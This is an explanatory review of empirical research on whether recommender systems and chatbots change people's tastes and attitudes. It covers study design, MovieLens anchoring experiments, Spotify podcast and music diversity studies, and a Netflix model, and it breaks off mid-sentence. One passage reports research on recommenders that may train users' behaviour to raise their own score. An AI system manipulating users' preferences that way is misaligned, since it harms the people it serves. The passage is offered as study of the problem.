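# Do recommenders and language models change what people want and think? The empirical evidence

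## What counts as a changed preference, and how a study can show it

Recommender systems are programs that select and order items for a user, generally by predicting what that user will click, watch or rate highly. They arrange the films on a streaming service and the posts in many social media feeds. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and text suggestions. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have tried to measure whether using these systems changes what people like and think. Their results are harder to interpret than they look, because different events can produce the same pattern in the data.

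If a woman who has never watched a Korean thriller finds one at the top of a streaming service's page, watches it and gives it four stars, there are several possible explanations. Perhaps she would always have enjoyed the film but had never come across it, in which case the service changed her exposure. Perhaps she knew the title but thought it was a horror film, and the recommendation gave her information by suggesting that it might suit her. Watching it may have given her a new liking for Korean thrillers, in which case her taste changed. Or she may have been bored and reported liking it only because the site had predicted four stars or because she thinks a researcher hopes to see them. Several of these can be true at once, and the service's log of views and ratings looks the same in every case. Even distinguishing exposure from information requires an experiment designed for that purpose,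 which researchers have managed on one film-rating site.

A preference is a person's ranking of options, seen in what they choose or say they like when the options and the information stay fixed. A preference has changed (a "taste change" in everyday terms) if the person would choose differently from the same options, with the same information, after the exposure has ended. This is the test for every study. To apply it to the woman, someone would have to offer her the same ten films a month later, with the same descriptions and no recommendations, and know what she would have picked if she had never seen the thriller.

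An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a tax or a candidate, and researchers usually measure it on a survey scale. A person's attitude can change even if their preferences don't. If a man turns against a tax because he learns that it will cost him money, the information has influenced his attitude, but he still wants what he wanted before.

Few studies fully meet the test, and researchers disagree about what to measure instead. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference much more broadly, as any mental process that produces liking or disliking. They also note that economists infer preferences from choices, while others ask people, who may not answer honestly and whose answers can depend on the wording. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven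 studies whose outcomes included attitude change, policy support, intentions and actual compliance, though any one of these can shift without the others.

### Stable tastes or constructed ones

Some economists would say that the woman's taste cannot have changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. Their best-known case is Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. On their account the listener wants appreciation of music, M, which he produces from listening time t and musical skill S:

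M = M(t, S), where S grows with the M of earlier periods and with education.

Each hour of listening adds to S, so the next hour yields more appreciation. Because appreciation now takes less time to produce, the listener consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before. They treat advertising in a similar way. A consumer gets satisfaction Z = g(A) · x from x units of a product, where A is the amount of advertising. The effective price of satisfaction is therefore the product's price divided by g(A). More advertising raises g because the consumer believes, rightly or wrongly, that she gets more from each unit.

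Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and defended it as useful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Under the test above, the trained listener who now picks the string quartet over the pop record, given the same facts, has changed his preference, whatever an economist calls the cause. The choice of the consumer who has seen the advertisement doesn't show a changed preference, because her information changed.

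Psychologists have suggested that people often have no settled ranking of options to change. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people seem to form a preference only when asked for it. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price for the riskier one. The gamblers focused more on the odds when choosing and on the payoff when pricing. Economists who tried to discredit the result reproduced it, although later experiments eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies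 the view that preferences are constructed to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it probably doesn't extend to simple, familiar ones such as what to have for breakfast.

A study of recommenders or chatbots has to ask both groups it compares the same question in the same form, because a star rating before exposure and a choice between films afterwards could disagree even if nothing had happened in between. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat asking the question as an intervention in how a preference forms.

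### Self-selection and assignment by chance

People choose what to see and use, which is called self-selection. As a result, a system's users differ from non-users before the system has had any effect. If viewers of partisan videos hold stronger views than other people, the videos may have strengthened their views, or people with strong views may have sought out the videos.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show that studying only willing users can mislead. In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or with another participant. Each then had a five-minute text chat with one or the other, assigned at random. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than people who talked to a human did. People who had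 wanted a human but got the AI did not find the conversation more empathic or enjoyable than one with a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups. A study of only the people who chose their partner would have missed that the chatbot's advantage depended on who was using it.

A randomised experiment assigns exposure by chance. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured, so the exposure explains any later difference beyond sampling error. Tastes also change on their own as people age and fashions pass, but this happens in both groups, so comparing them accounts for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies the same standard in simulation, comparing users' preferences with how they would have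 developed without a recommender.

Random assignment can establish what caused a difference without showing what changed. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of the human group. The assignment caused that gap, but it is much less clear that preferences changed, because the AI group also found AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, and so chose with new information. They also answered straight after the conversation, when, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the effect may have been freshest. The gap also compares talking to an AI with talking to a human, rather than with no conversation. Going by the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had picked AI beforehand, so most of the movement came from people who talked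 to a human and then wanted a human again.

People do not always comply with their assignment. Someone who has agreed to stay off social media for a month may log in anyway, and comparing only the people who complied would reintroduce self-selection. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to one group and everyone assigned to the other, including people who did not comply or barely saw the material. This understates the effect on people who receive the treatment. If half the treatment group takes up the treatment and nobody in the comparison group does, an effect of 0.2 on the people who took it up appears as 0.1.

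Recommender systems add another difficulty, a feedback loop in which the system learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. The woman watches the thriller because it is at the top of her page. The system records a liking for thrillers and shows her more, she watches some of those, and its predictions improve. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that better predictions then have three possible causes that are hard to tell apart: the system may model its users' tastes more accurately, their tastes may have changed, or it may have trained them to behave in ways that raise its score. The logs are consistent with all three, so researchers who have only logs need some other way to separate them, such as automated accounts that follow recommendations and have no tastes of their own.

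### Answers given to please the researcher

Experiments, unlike logs, are open to demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect. Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about immigration, and then has to rate immigration policy, can probably guess that the researchers expect their views to have shifted.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much participants' desire to please researchers affects results. They repeated five well-known designs from political science with more than 12,000 people, and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. In one design, participants chose between news items from outlets that favoured or opposed their party. If people try to please, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis, but on average it was not. Adding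 a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis raised one effect by 14 percentage points on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but the same offer had no detectable effect in samples from the survey firm Qualtrics.

Some participants might have guessed the study's purpose without being told, so Mummolo and Peterson also calculated a cautious upper limit for the resulting bias. A bias of that size would inflate a typical effect from about 0.18 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that this matters only for studies looking for very small effects.

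Other studies mostly support this. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, pushed participants hard in opposite directions and could not erase or reverse the results of four classic experiments. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and judged the likely impact limited. But in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) shifted participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted and estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks, which is modest compared with a large treatment effect but as big as many small ones.

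Mummolo and Peterson's explanation of their own result is also a reason for caution. Many of their participants could not identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it, so part of the protection seems to come from inattention. A person in a live conversation with a chatbot is presumably paying more attention, and so may be less protected.

### How large an effect is, and how small a one a study can find

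Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much answers vary in a population. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 s.d. moves the median person from being more favourable than 50% of the original population to being more favourable than about 54%. A shift of 0.4 s.d. raises that to about 66%. Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 s.d. as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre for randomised evaluations, explains that these rules of thumb come from laboratory experiments on undergraduates and may be unrealistic elsewhere.

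Studies usually report effects on yes/no questions in percentage points. Converting these to standard deviations (s.d.) depends on the share p of people who say yes, because the standard deviation of the answers is √(p(1 − p)). This is close to 0.5 for p between 0.3 and 0.7, so a rise of 5 percentage points is about 0.1 s.d. When only 5% say yes, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the same rise is 0.23 s.d.

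The conversion also depends on what is shifting. Suppose people say yes once their underlying attitude passes some threshold, and everyone's attitude moves up by 0.1 s.d. If 50% said yes before, 54% will now, but if 5% did, the share rises only to 6.1%. A rise of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is different from a rise of 4 percentage points in the share saying yes, since everybody may have moved slightly without anyone changing sides.

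| Shift in attitude (s.d.) | Median person moves to percentile | "Yes" share that began at 5% | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51 | 5.3% | 17,400 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 6.1% | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 7.4% | 390 |
| 0.4 | 66 | 10.7% | 98 |

The last column comes from the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention "usually" means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) s.d. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant, and for that to happen four times in five the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. The two add up to 2.8, the multiplier in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*:

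minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) s.d.

With 1,000 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is 0.125 standard deviations. Rearranging the formula gives n = 2 × (2.8 / effect)², so detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400 people per group. Incomplete take-up increases the sample needed. If only half the treatment group is exposed, then by J-PAL's formula the study needs four times the sample, or about 70,000 people per group, to detect an effect of 0.03 on the people exposed.

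Researchers can detect smaller effects by asking the same question before the exposure and removing the part of the later answer that the earlier one predicts. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the remaining spread is 0.6 s.d., and a study with 1,000 people per group can detect an effect of 0.075 s.d. However, asking the first question may affect the second answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry, but a later paper on repeated measure designs in survey experiments objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples.

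The same arithmetic applies when a study finds no effect. With 1,000 people per group and no earlier measurement, an estimate of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.09 s.d. This result is good evidence against an effect of 0.4 s.d. but almost no evidence against one of 0.03 s.d.

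## Predicted ratings and what people then say they like

MovieLens is a free film-recommendation site, created in 1997 and run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. It uses people's ratings of films they have seen to predict how they would rate others. The site displays these predictions beside the films, so users often see the prediction before giving their own rating. Seeing a number can pull a later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The answers shifted towards the number on the wheel.

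In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether predicted ratings have a similar effect. They asked MovieLens users to re-rate films, some of which appeared with a "prediction" that was really the user's own earlier rating raised or lowered by one star. When users saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw an altered one, they tended to move towards it, and some switched between negative and positive ratings, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release on the work. In a second experiment, users rated films they had not rated before, and their ratings leaned towards the prediction whether it was genuine or altered.

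The users in the re-rating experiment had watched the films before it began, so a false prediction can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching them. It may have changed what they remembered, or led them to choose four stars when three and four both seemed about right. They also seem to have sensed that something was wrong, since they said they were dissatisfied with the inaccurate predictions.

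### Ratings given straight after watching

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, avoided relying on old memories by having people rate something they had just seen. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. People who saw the high number before the episode rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number first and 3.22 for a control group that saw no prediction.

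The second experiment used a real recommender system, trained on the ratings that people in the first experiment gave to other programmes. For each of 197 new participants, it picked a programme they had never seen. Some participants saw its true prediction, others saw the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and a control group saw none. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes so that the system could learn their taste, then rated 40 more while seeing its predictions. Ten of those predictions were genuine, and the researchers had raised or lowered the other 30 by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points.

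In every comparison below, the high and low predictions were 3 points apart. The last column divides the gap in ratings by 3.

| Experiment | Gap between average ratings | Movement per point of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, prediction seen before the episode | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy, prediction seen after the episode | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy, prediction from a system "in its early stages" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
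| Programme chosen by a real recommender | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 1.06 | 0.35 |

For the jokes, the shift in ratings grew roughly linearly with the size of the alteration. The correlation between the two averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals, although with only 40 ratings each, some of that spread must be chance. Ratings moved about twice as far for jokes as for television programmes, perhaps because someone who has watched a programme for twenty minutes has more information to base a rating on than someone reading their seventieth joke.

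The effects are large compared with those in the previous section, at 0.71 standard deviations for the comedy and 0.53 for the real recommender, but the estimates are imprecise. With about 30 people per group, the comedy experiment would usually detect only effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or larger, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate the true effect. The joke experiment is reassuring on this point because it compares each person with themselves over many ratings.

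In the second experiment, the system recommended only programmes with predicted ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, to leave room for the alterations. Participants were therefore rating programmes they were expected to find middling, and the displayed rating may have much less effect on how people rate programmes they love or can't stand.

### Enjoyment, reporting or uncertainty

These results have several possible explanations. People who expect a good comedy may actually enjoy it more. Or they may enjoy it no more than anyone else but give it a higher rating. Or they may be unsure how much they liked it and use the prediction as a clue.

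Some participants in the comedy experiment saw the prediction only after watching, when it could no longer affect how much they enjoyed the episode. Their ratings moved nearly as much as those of people who saw it beforehand, which is evidence against the idea that the prediction made people enjoy the episode more. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that anchoring probably operates while a person is working out an answer. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference of 0.15 points between the two timings has a standard error of about 0.33, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable contribution from enjoyment.

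Some participants read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Their high and low groups differed by 0.25 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers inferred that people don't simply shift their ratings towards any number they see, and repeated this in the journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). The support for this inference is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 could itself be due to chance. If the inference is right, people treat a prediction as evidence about their own taste. That fits Slovic's view that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it, though it seems odd in someone who has just watched the programme.

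Participants may also have agreed with the predictions out of politeness, since a message that begins "our recommender system thinks" comes from the people running the study. But De Quidt and colleagues' estimates of such demand effects were far smaller than these shifts, so politeness probably explains only a small part of them.

In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues found that displaying predicted ratings graphically biased people's later ratings less than displaying them as numbers, although no format removed the bias. Emory Business reported in *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020) that the bias was particularly strong when people saw a specific figure, such as a percentage or a mark out of ten. Part of the cause is what the researchers call scale compatibility, meaning that people can easily reuse a prediction of 4.5 stars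 when asked for a rating in stars. The difference between formats suggests that predictions don't work only by making people enjoy things more, since a graphic with the same message should then bias ratings as much as a number.

In a 2021 paper, the same four researchers studied ranked lists of recommendations, some based on personal predictions and others on the average rating from all users. Neither kind of list detectably changed how people rated the items afterwards, but the bias returned when the lists included numerical ratings. So seeing a number seems to affect people's ratings more than being told that they will like an item or that everyone else does.

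Copying a figure can't be the whole explanation, because predicted ratings also affect how much people say they would pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same group asked people to price digital songs. Randomly assigned star ratings changed the amounts, even when participants had to listen to a sample of the song first. A star rating can't be copied directly as a dollar price, so this is better evidence that the prediction changes people's judgement of the song. It still isn't evidence that their tastes changed, because a buyer who is unsure about a song after one hearing can sensibly pay more if a system designed to predict her taste rates it highly. Prices are also unstable measures of liking, as Slovic's casino gamblers showed.

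The experiments show that displaying a predicted rating changes the rating people report, and probably also how much they think they like something when they are unsure. They don't show that preferences changed, because no participants came back later to choose again without seeing predictions.

### Recommendations and beliefs about unseen films

Outside the laboratory, people usually see a prediction while they are deciding what to watch, long before they rate anything. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on MovieLens that tested whether a recommendation works by bringing a film to someone's attention or by giving them reason to think they would like it. The figures below come from the paper's first version, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022).

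For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them in rank order into sets of three. They randomly assigned one film in each set to a control group, one to an exposure group and one to a recommendation group. The films in a set had nearly the same predicted rating for that user, so a later difference in viewing could not be due to the site recommending better films. Randomising each user's films also allowed comparisons within the same user.

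When users visited the site, they filled in a survey about ten films from the exposure and recommendation groups. For each film, the survey showed only the title and poster, and asked users who hadn't seen it what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The survey counted as the "exposure" because users had to think about a film to say what they expected of it. Users then went to the home page, where eight films from the recommendation group appeared as their top picks with predicted ratings. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people.

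Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure raised this by 0.2 percentage points and recommendation by a further 1.8, to about 3.2% in the recommendation group. These figures cover only sets of three films in which at least one actually appeared in a survey or among the top picks. This evidence suggests that recommendations increase viewing mainly through the information they give users, and that exposure alone has little effect.

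That split depends on how the researchers counted viewing. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so they relied on users' reports. The figures above use their stricter measure, which draws on the viewing dates users gave and whether they had earlier marked the film as unseen. When the researchers instead counted every rating a user entered, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3, which makes the two almost equal. The stricter measure is probably better, because a survey about a film can remind people to rate something they saw years ago. But the "information" part also contains some exposure, because a recommended film appeared on the home page with a link to its details, while a film in the survey was one of ten posters with nothing to click on.

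The survey answers give more direct evidence about the role of information. Among films in the exposure group, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were about 3 points less likely to watch if they were completely uncertain about their rating than if they were completely certain. On average, recommendations had no detectable effect on users' expected ratings or their certainty. But among users who began unsure, recommendations moved expected ratings towards the site's prediction and made users a little more certain.

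But the measured changes in belief were tiny. For a user who began completely unsure, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction and reduced uncertainty by about 2% of the scale. If beliefs affect viewing as strongly as the survey answers suggest, shifts of that size would raise viewing by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a small fraction of the total effect. Aridor and colleagues reasonably reply that they could measure a second belief only for films the user still hadn't watched, so the people whom a recommendation persuaded most had already watched the film and dropped out of the comparison. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, and beliefs moved further among those who did. The experiment shows clearly that recommendations cause viewing,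 and it provides good but less complete evidence that they do so through beliefs.

A change in what people believe about films can look like a change in taste. Suppose the woman from the previous section has avoided Korean thrillers because she expects to give them two stars. The site predicts four, so she raises her guess, watches one and enjoys it. She now expects to enjoy similar films, and by the autumn she has watched six. Her viewing history suggests a new taste for thrillers, but she may have been likely to enjoy them all along. Aridor and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning. Watching a film affected people's beliefs about similar films, whereas a recommendation alone did not.

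This is why researchers need to ask people what they expect before they choose. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides such answers for research on recommendations. The answers can show that a choice followed a change in expectations, so a change in taste isn't needed to explain it. But they can't rule out a change in taste, because the woman's expected ratings would also have risen if watching thrillers had gradually made her fonder of them.

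### Anchored ratings as training data

The system also uses the ratings it has influenced to make new predictions. Suppose a man would give a film 3 stars if he saw no prediction, but the site predicts 4. If his rating moves 0.35 points toward the prediction for each point of difference, as the joke experiment might suggest, he reports 3.35. The site's measured error falls from 1 point to 0.65, although its prediction is no better. It then stores 3.35 as a measure of his taste and uses it to predict his ratings of other films and other people's ratings of this one. Another user may also report 3.35 after seeing a low prediction for a film she liked more, and the system will treat the two ratings as the same.

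Adomavicius and colleagues describe this as contamination of the system's inputs. It matters for research as well as business because thousands of papers have used MovieLens ratings, many to test how well new algorithms predict ratings. An algorithm could have an unfair advantage in these tests if it resembles the one whose predictions users saw when they rated movies.

The experiments suggest that the false gain in accuracy is smaller than the arithmetic implies. Adomavicius and colleagues reported averages and spreads that allow a rough estimate of the system's typical error when people saw its true prediction and when they saw none. For jokes, the error was about 0.99 points with the prediction shown and 1.07 without it, an apparent improvement of 8%. For television programmes, there was no improvement (0.97 with the prediction and 0.95 without). Much of the gap between predictions and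 ratings may come from people using the scale inconsistently, which showing them a prediction doesn't remove.

People who want to promote a film can also deliberately inflate its predicted rating by flooding a site with high ratings. Designers had expected disappointed viewers to correct the prediction by coming back and rating the film honestly. The Minnesota group pointed out in 2003 that this correction takes longer if the inflated prediction also pulls those viewers' ratings upwards.

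The group recommended interfaces that let people concentrate on rating and ignore the prediction. Hiding the prediction while people rate should help, but in the comedy experiment a prediction people saw before a twenty-minute episode still affected their ratings afterwards. Hiding it also would not help a system that learns from what people watch, because the MovieLens users watched recommended films more than twice as often as equally promising films the site had held back.

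## Spotify and Netflix: recommendations and the range of what people consume

Recommendations can affect how varied people's consumption is, as well as which items they choose. Suppose three people all listen to the same two popular podcasts, one about news and one about football. A recommender then leads each of them to replace both with a different niche show, one about beekeeping, one about chess and one about Roman history. Individual diversity, which is how varied one person's consumption is, has fallen because each person now listens to one show instead of two. But aggregate diversity, which is how varied all users' consumption is together, has risen because the group now listens to three shows instead of two.

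A recommender can also widen the range of what each person consumes while narrowing the range across the group. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each person then consumes two items instead of one, but the group consumes only two different items instead of four.

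### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify began a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them could see a shelf of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For about half, chosen at random, a model picked the podcasts using their music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their gender, age group and country.

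Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 0.08 per person to 0.10, or by 0.04 standard deviations. The averages were low because almost everyone in both groups ignored the podcasts. The increase came entirely from more people trying one (6.5% of users instead of 4.8%). Holtz and colleagues estimated that people who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly less with personalisation.

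They measured individual diversity by entropy, calculated from the share s of a person's streams that falls in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime:

entropy = −Σ s ln(s)

Someone who sticks to one category scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between two scores 0.69. Aggregate diversity measures how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix. The table shows the effect of personalisation on streams that began on the home page, where the shelf was, and on streams that began elsewhere in the app.

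| Outcome | Whole app | Home page | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who streamed a podcast | +36.3% | +59.2% | +12.6% |
| Streams per person | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Individual diversity, among people who streamed | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Aggregate diversity | +6.0% | +14.0% | No detectable change |

The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the rise in streams. People who streamed nothing have an entropy of zero, so if the average includes them, individual diversity rose by 21% because more people streamed something. If they are left out, the two groups of listeners aren't comparable, because the personalised group's listeners include people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed either way, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. But that estimate depends on the assumption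 that age, gender and length of membership capture the relevant differences between these people and those who streamed only because of personalisation, and these traits explain less than 1% of the variation in who streamed.

These scores are also based on very little listening. People in the comparison group who streamed any podcasts averaged about 1.6 streams each. A podcast can have several category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among them. One episode of a show with four tags therefore scores 1.39, twice as much as two episodes of two shows with one tag each. Some of the measured narrowing may have occurred only because the personalised suggestions had fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues say they can't separate out this effect. The scores are therefore weak evidence that anyone's taste narrowed.

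The increase in aggregate diversity is easier to accept, partly because the control group's shelf showed the same ten popular podcasts to everyone of the same age group, gender and country. Nearly any personalised list would have made listening vary more between people. Streams were also less concentrated on the biggest shows. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every podcast gets equal streams and approaches 1 when a single podcast gets them all, fell from 0.69 to 0.64 among the top 1,000 podcasts.

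Holtz and colleagues take the changes elsewhere in the app as a sign that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own, and perhaps their preferences. A simpler explanation is that the shelf disappeared once a person had streamed or followed any podcast, so someone who found a show there often had to use search or their library to find the next episode. That would count as listening elsewhere even if their interests hadn't changed.

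### After the recommendations stopped

When the experiment ended on 2 May, Spotify removed the shelf for everyone. Both groups then had much the same app, so comparing them comes close to the first section's test of a changed preference. The differences between the groups in the number of streams and in both kinds of diversity shrank quickly, on the home page and elsewhere, and some disappeared.

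The first few weeks are the most informative, because in late May Spotify brought back the personalised shelf for all users, in a less prominent position. Any later convergence could also have occurred because the control group was now getting personalised suggestions. The early fading suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions left little lasting change in taste, or even in habit, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of ten years on a personalised service.

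### Why studies of diversity disagree

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in space, with songs that often appear in the same playlists close together, and measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. They measured this separately for music people found through searches or their own collections and music Spotify chose through radio stations and personalised or curated playlists. For the vast majority of users, the music Spotify chose was less varied. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had tended to shift away from the music Spotify chose.

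Neither result shows that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want to explore. Recommendations may also attract people whose tastes are already narrow. In a one-week randomised test on 540,000 users of the free service, ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised streams by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones. If recommendations suit people with narrow tastes better, those people will probably use them more, which would produce the same pattern without any narrowing.

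*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) found that people who started using Spotify listened more widely. The study used records from a service that tracked people's listening across many platforms, and matched 448 new Spotify users with 448 similar people who hadn't joined. More than 24 weeks after joining, the new users were playing an estimated 49% more music, and 32% more artists each week, than they would have without Spotify. Their listening was also less concentrated on a few favourites.

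This was not a randomised experiment, and someone might join Spotify just as their interest in music is growing. The two groups followed similar trends before the new users joined, so growing interest is less likely to explain the whole effect. The bigger problem here is that joining Spotify changes much more than recommendations. Someone who used to pay for each song can now play about 30 million at no extra cost, and may listen more widely even if their tastes haven't changed. Spotify introduced Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist of unfamiliar songs, less than two weeks before the data ended. Datta and colleagues also found that people replayed a smaller share of their newly discovered artists after joining, as one would expect if trying new artists had become free.

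*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised field experiment on retail purchases. According to Holtz and colleagues, the recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, but reduced aggregate diversity, which is the reverse of the podcast finding. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, say that shoppers explored new products, but largely the same ones as each other.

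| Study | Comparison | One person's range | Everyone's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised or popular suggestions | Narrower | Wider |
| Anderson and colleagues | Music chosen by Spotify or by the user | Narrower | Not measured |
| Datta and colleagues | Joining Spotify or not | Wider | Not measured |
| Lee and Hosanagar | A recommender or none | Same or wider | Narrower |

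Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The measures can't be the main reason they disagree about aggregate diversity, because Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were spread across products, and when Holtz and colleagues did the same for podcasts, aggregate diversity still rose. What the recommender is compared with probably matters more. A recommender that steers people towards fairly popular products will concentrate sales compared with having no recommender, but may spread them out compared with a bestseller list. If so, both experiments could be right, and neither supports a general claim that recommenders narrow or broaden what people consume.

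### Attitudes to an unfamiliar genre

These four studies counted what people played or bought. Porcaro and colleagues instead asked people how they felt about electronic music, and asked again a month after they had stopped hearing it. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who weren't keen listeners to the music, and analysed the answers of 94. For four weeks, participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday. One group heard a different electronic genre each day, while the other heard only trance. The researchers chose the tracks, so the study tested varied exposure, not a working recommender.

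Participants rated how often they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music, from never (0) to every day (5). Openness rose slightly by the end of the four weeks, though chance alone would produce a rise that large about 10% of the time. The evidence for a rise was weaker a month later. Participants also sorted genre names and pleasant or unpleasant words as fast as they could, a test meant to reveal associations they might not report. If anything, their associations with electronic music became less favourable, moving from slightly positive towards neutral.

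Hearing more varied music made no detectable difference to either score. But by the formula in the first section, a comparison between two groups of about 47 people would usually detect an effect only if it were at least about 0.58 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The study also had no control group that heard no electronic music, so the small changes in both groups could come from participants answering the same questions six times, or from their guessing what researchers who sent them electronic music every day would like to hear.

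The varied group looked up the full tracks more often, with a median of 15 people per session against 9 in the trance group. They also ended up agreeing more strongly that electronic music is a varied genre. What they knew about the music changed, with no detectable change in how open they were to hearing it.

### Netflix without personalisation

Netflix recommends shows to people who are already likely to watch them, so viewing records alone can't show how much the recommendations matter. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of existing tastes, using a statistical model of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Most of the researchers work for Netflix. In the model, each person chooses at most one title a day. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the person's current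 tastes, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it.

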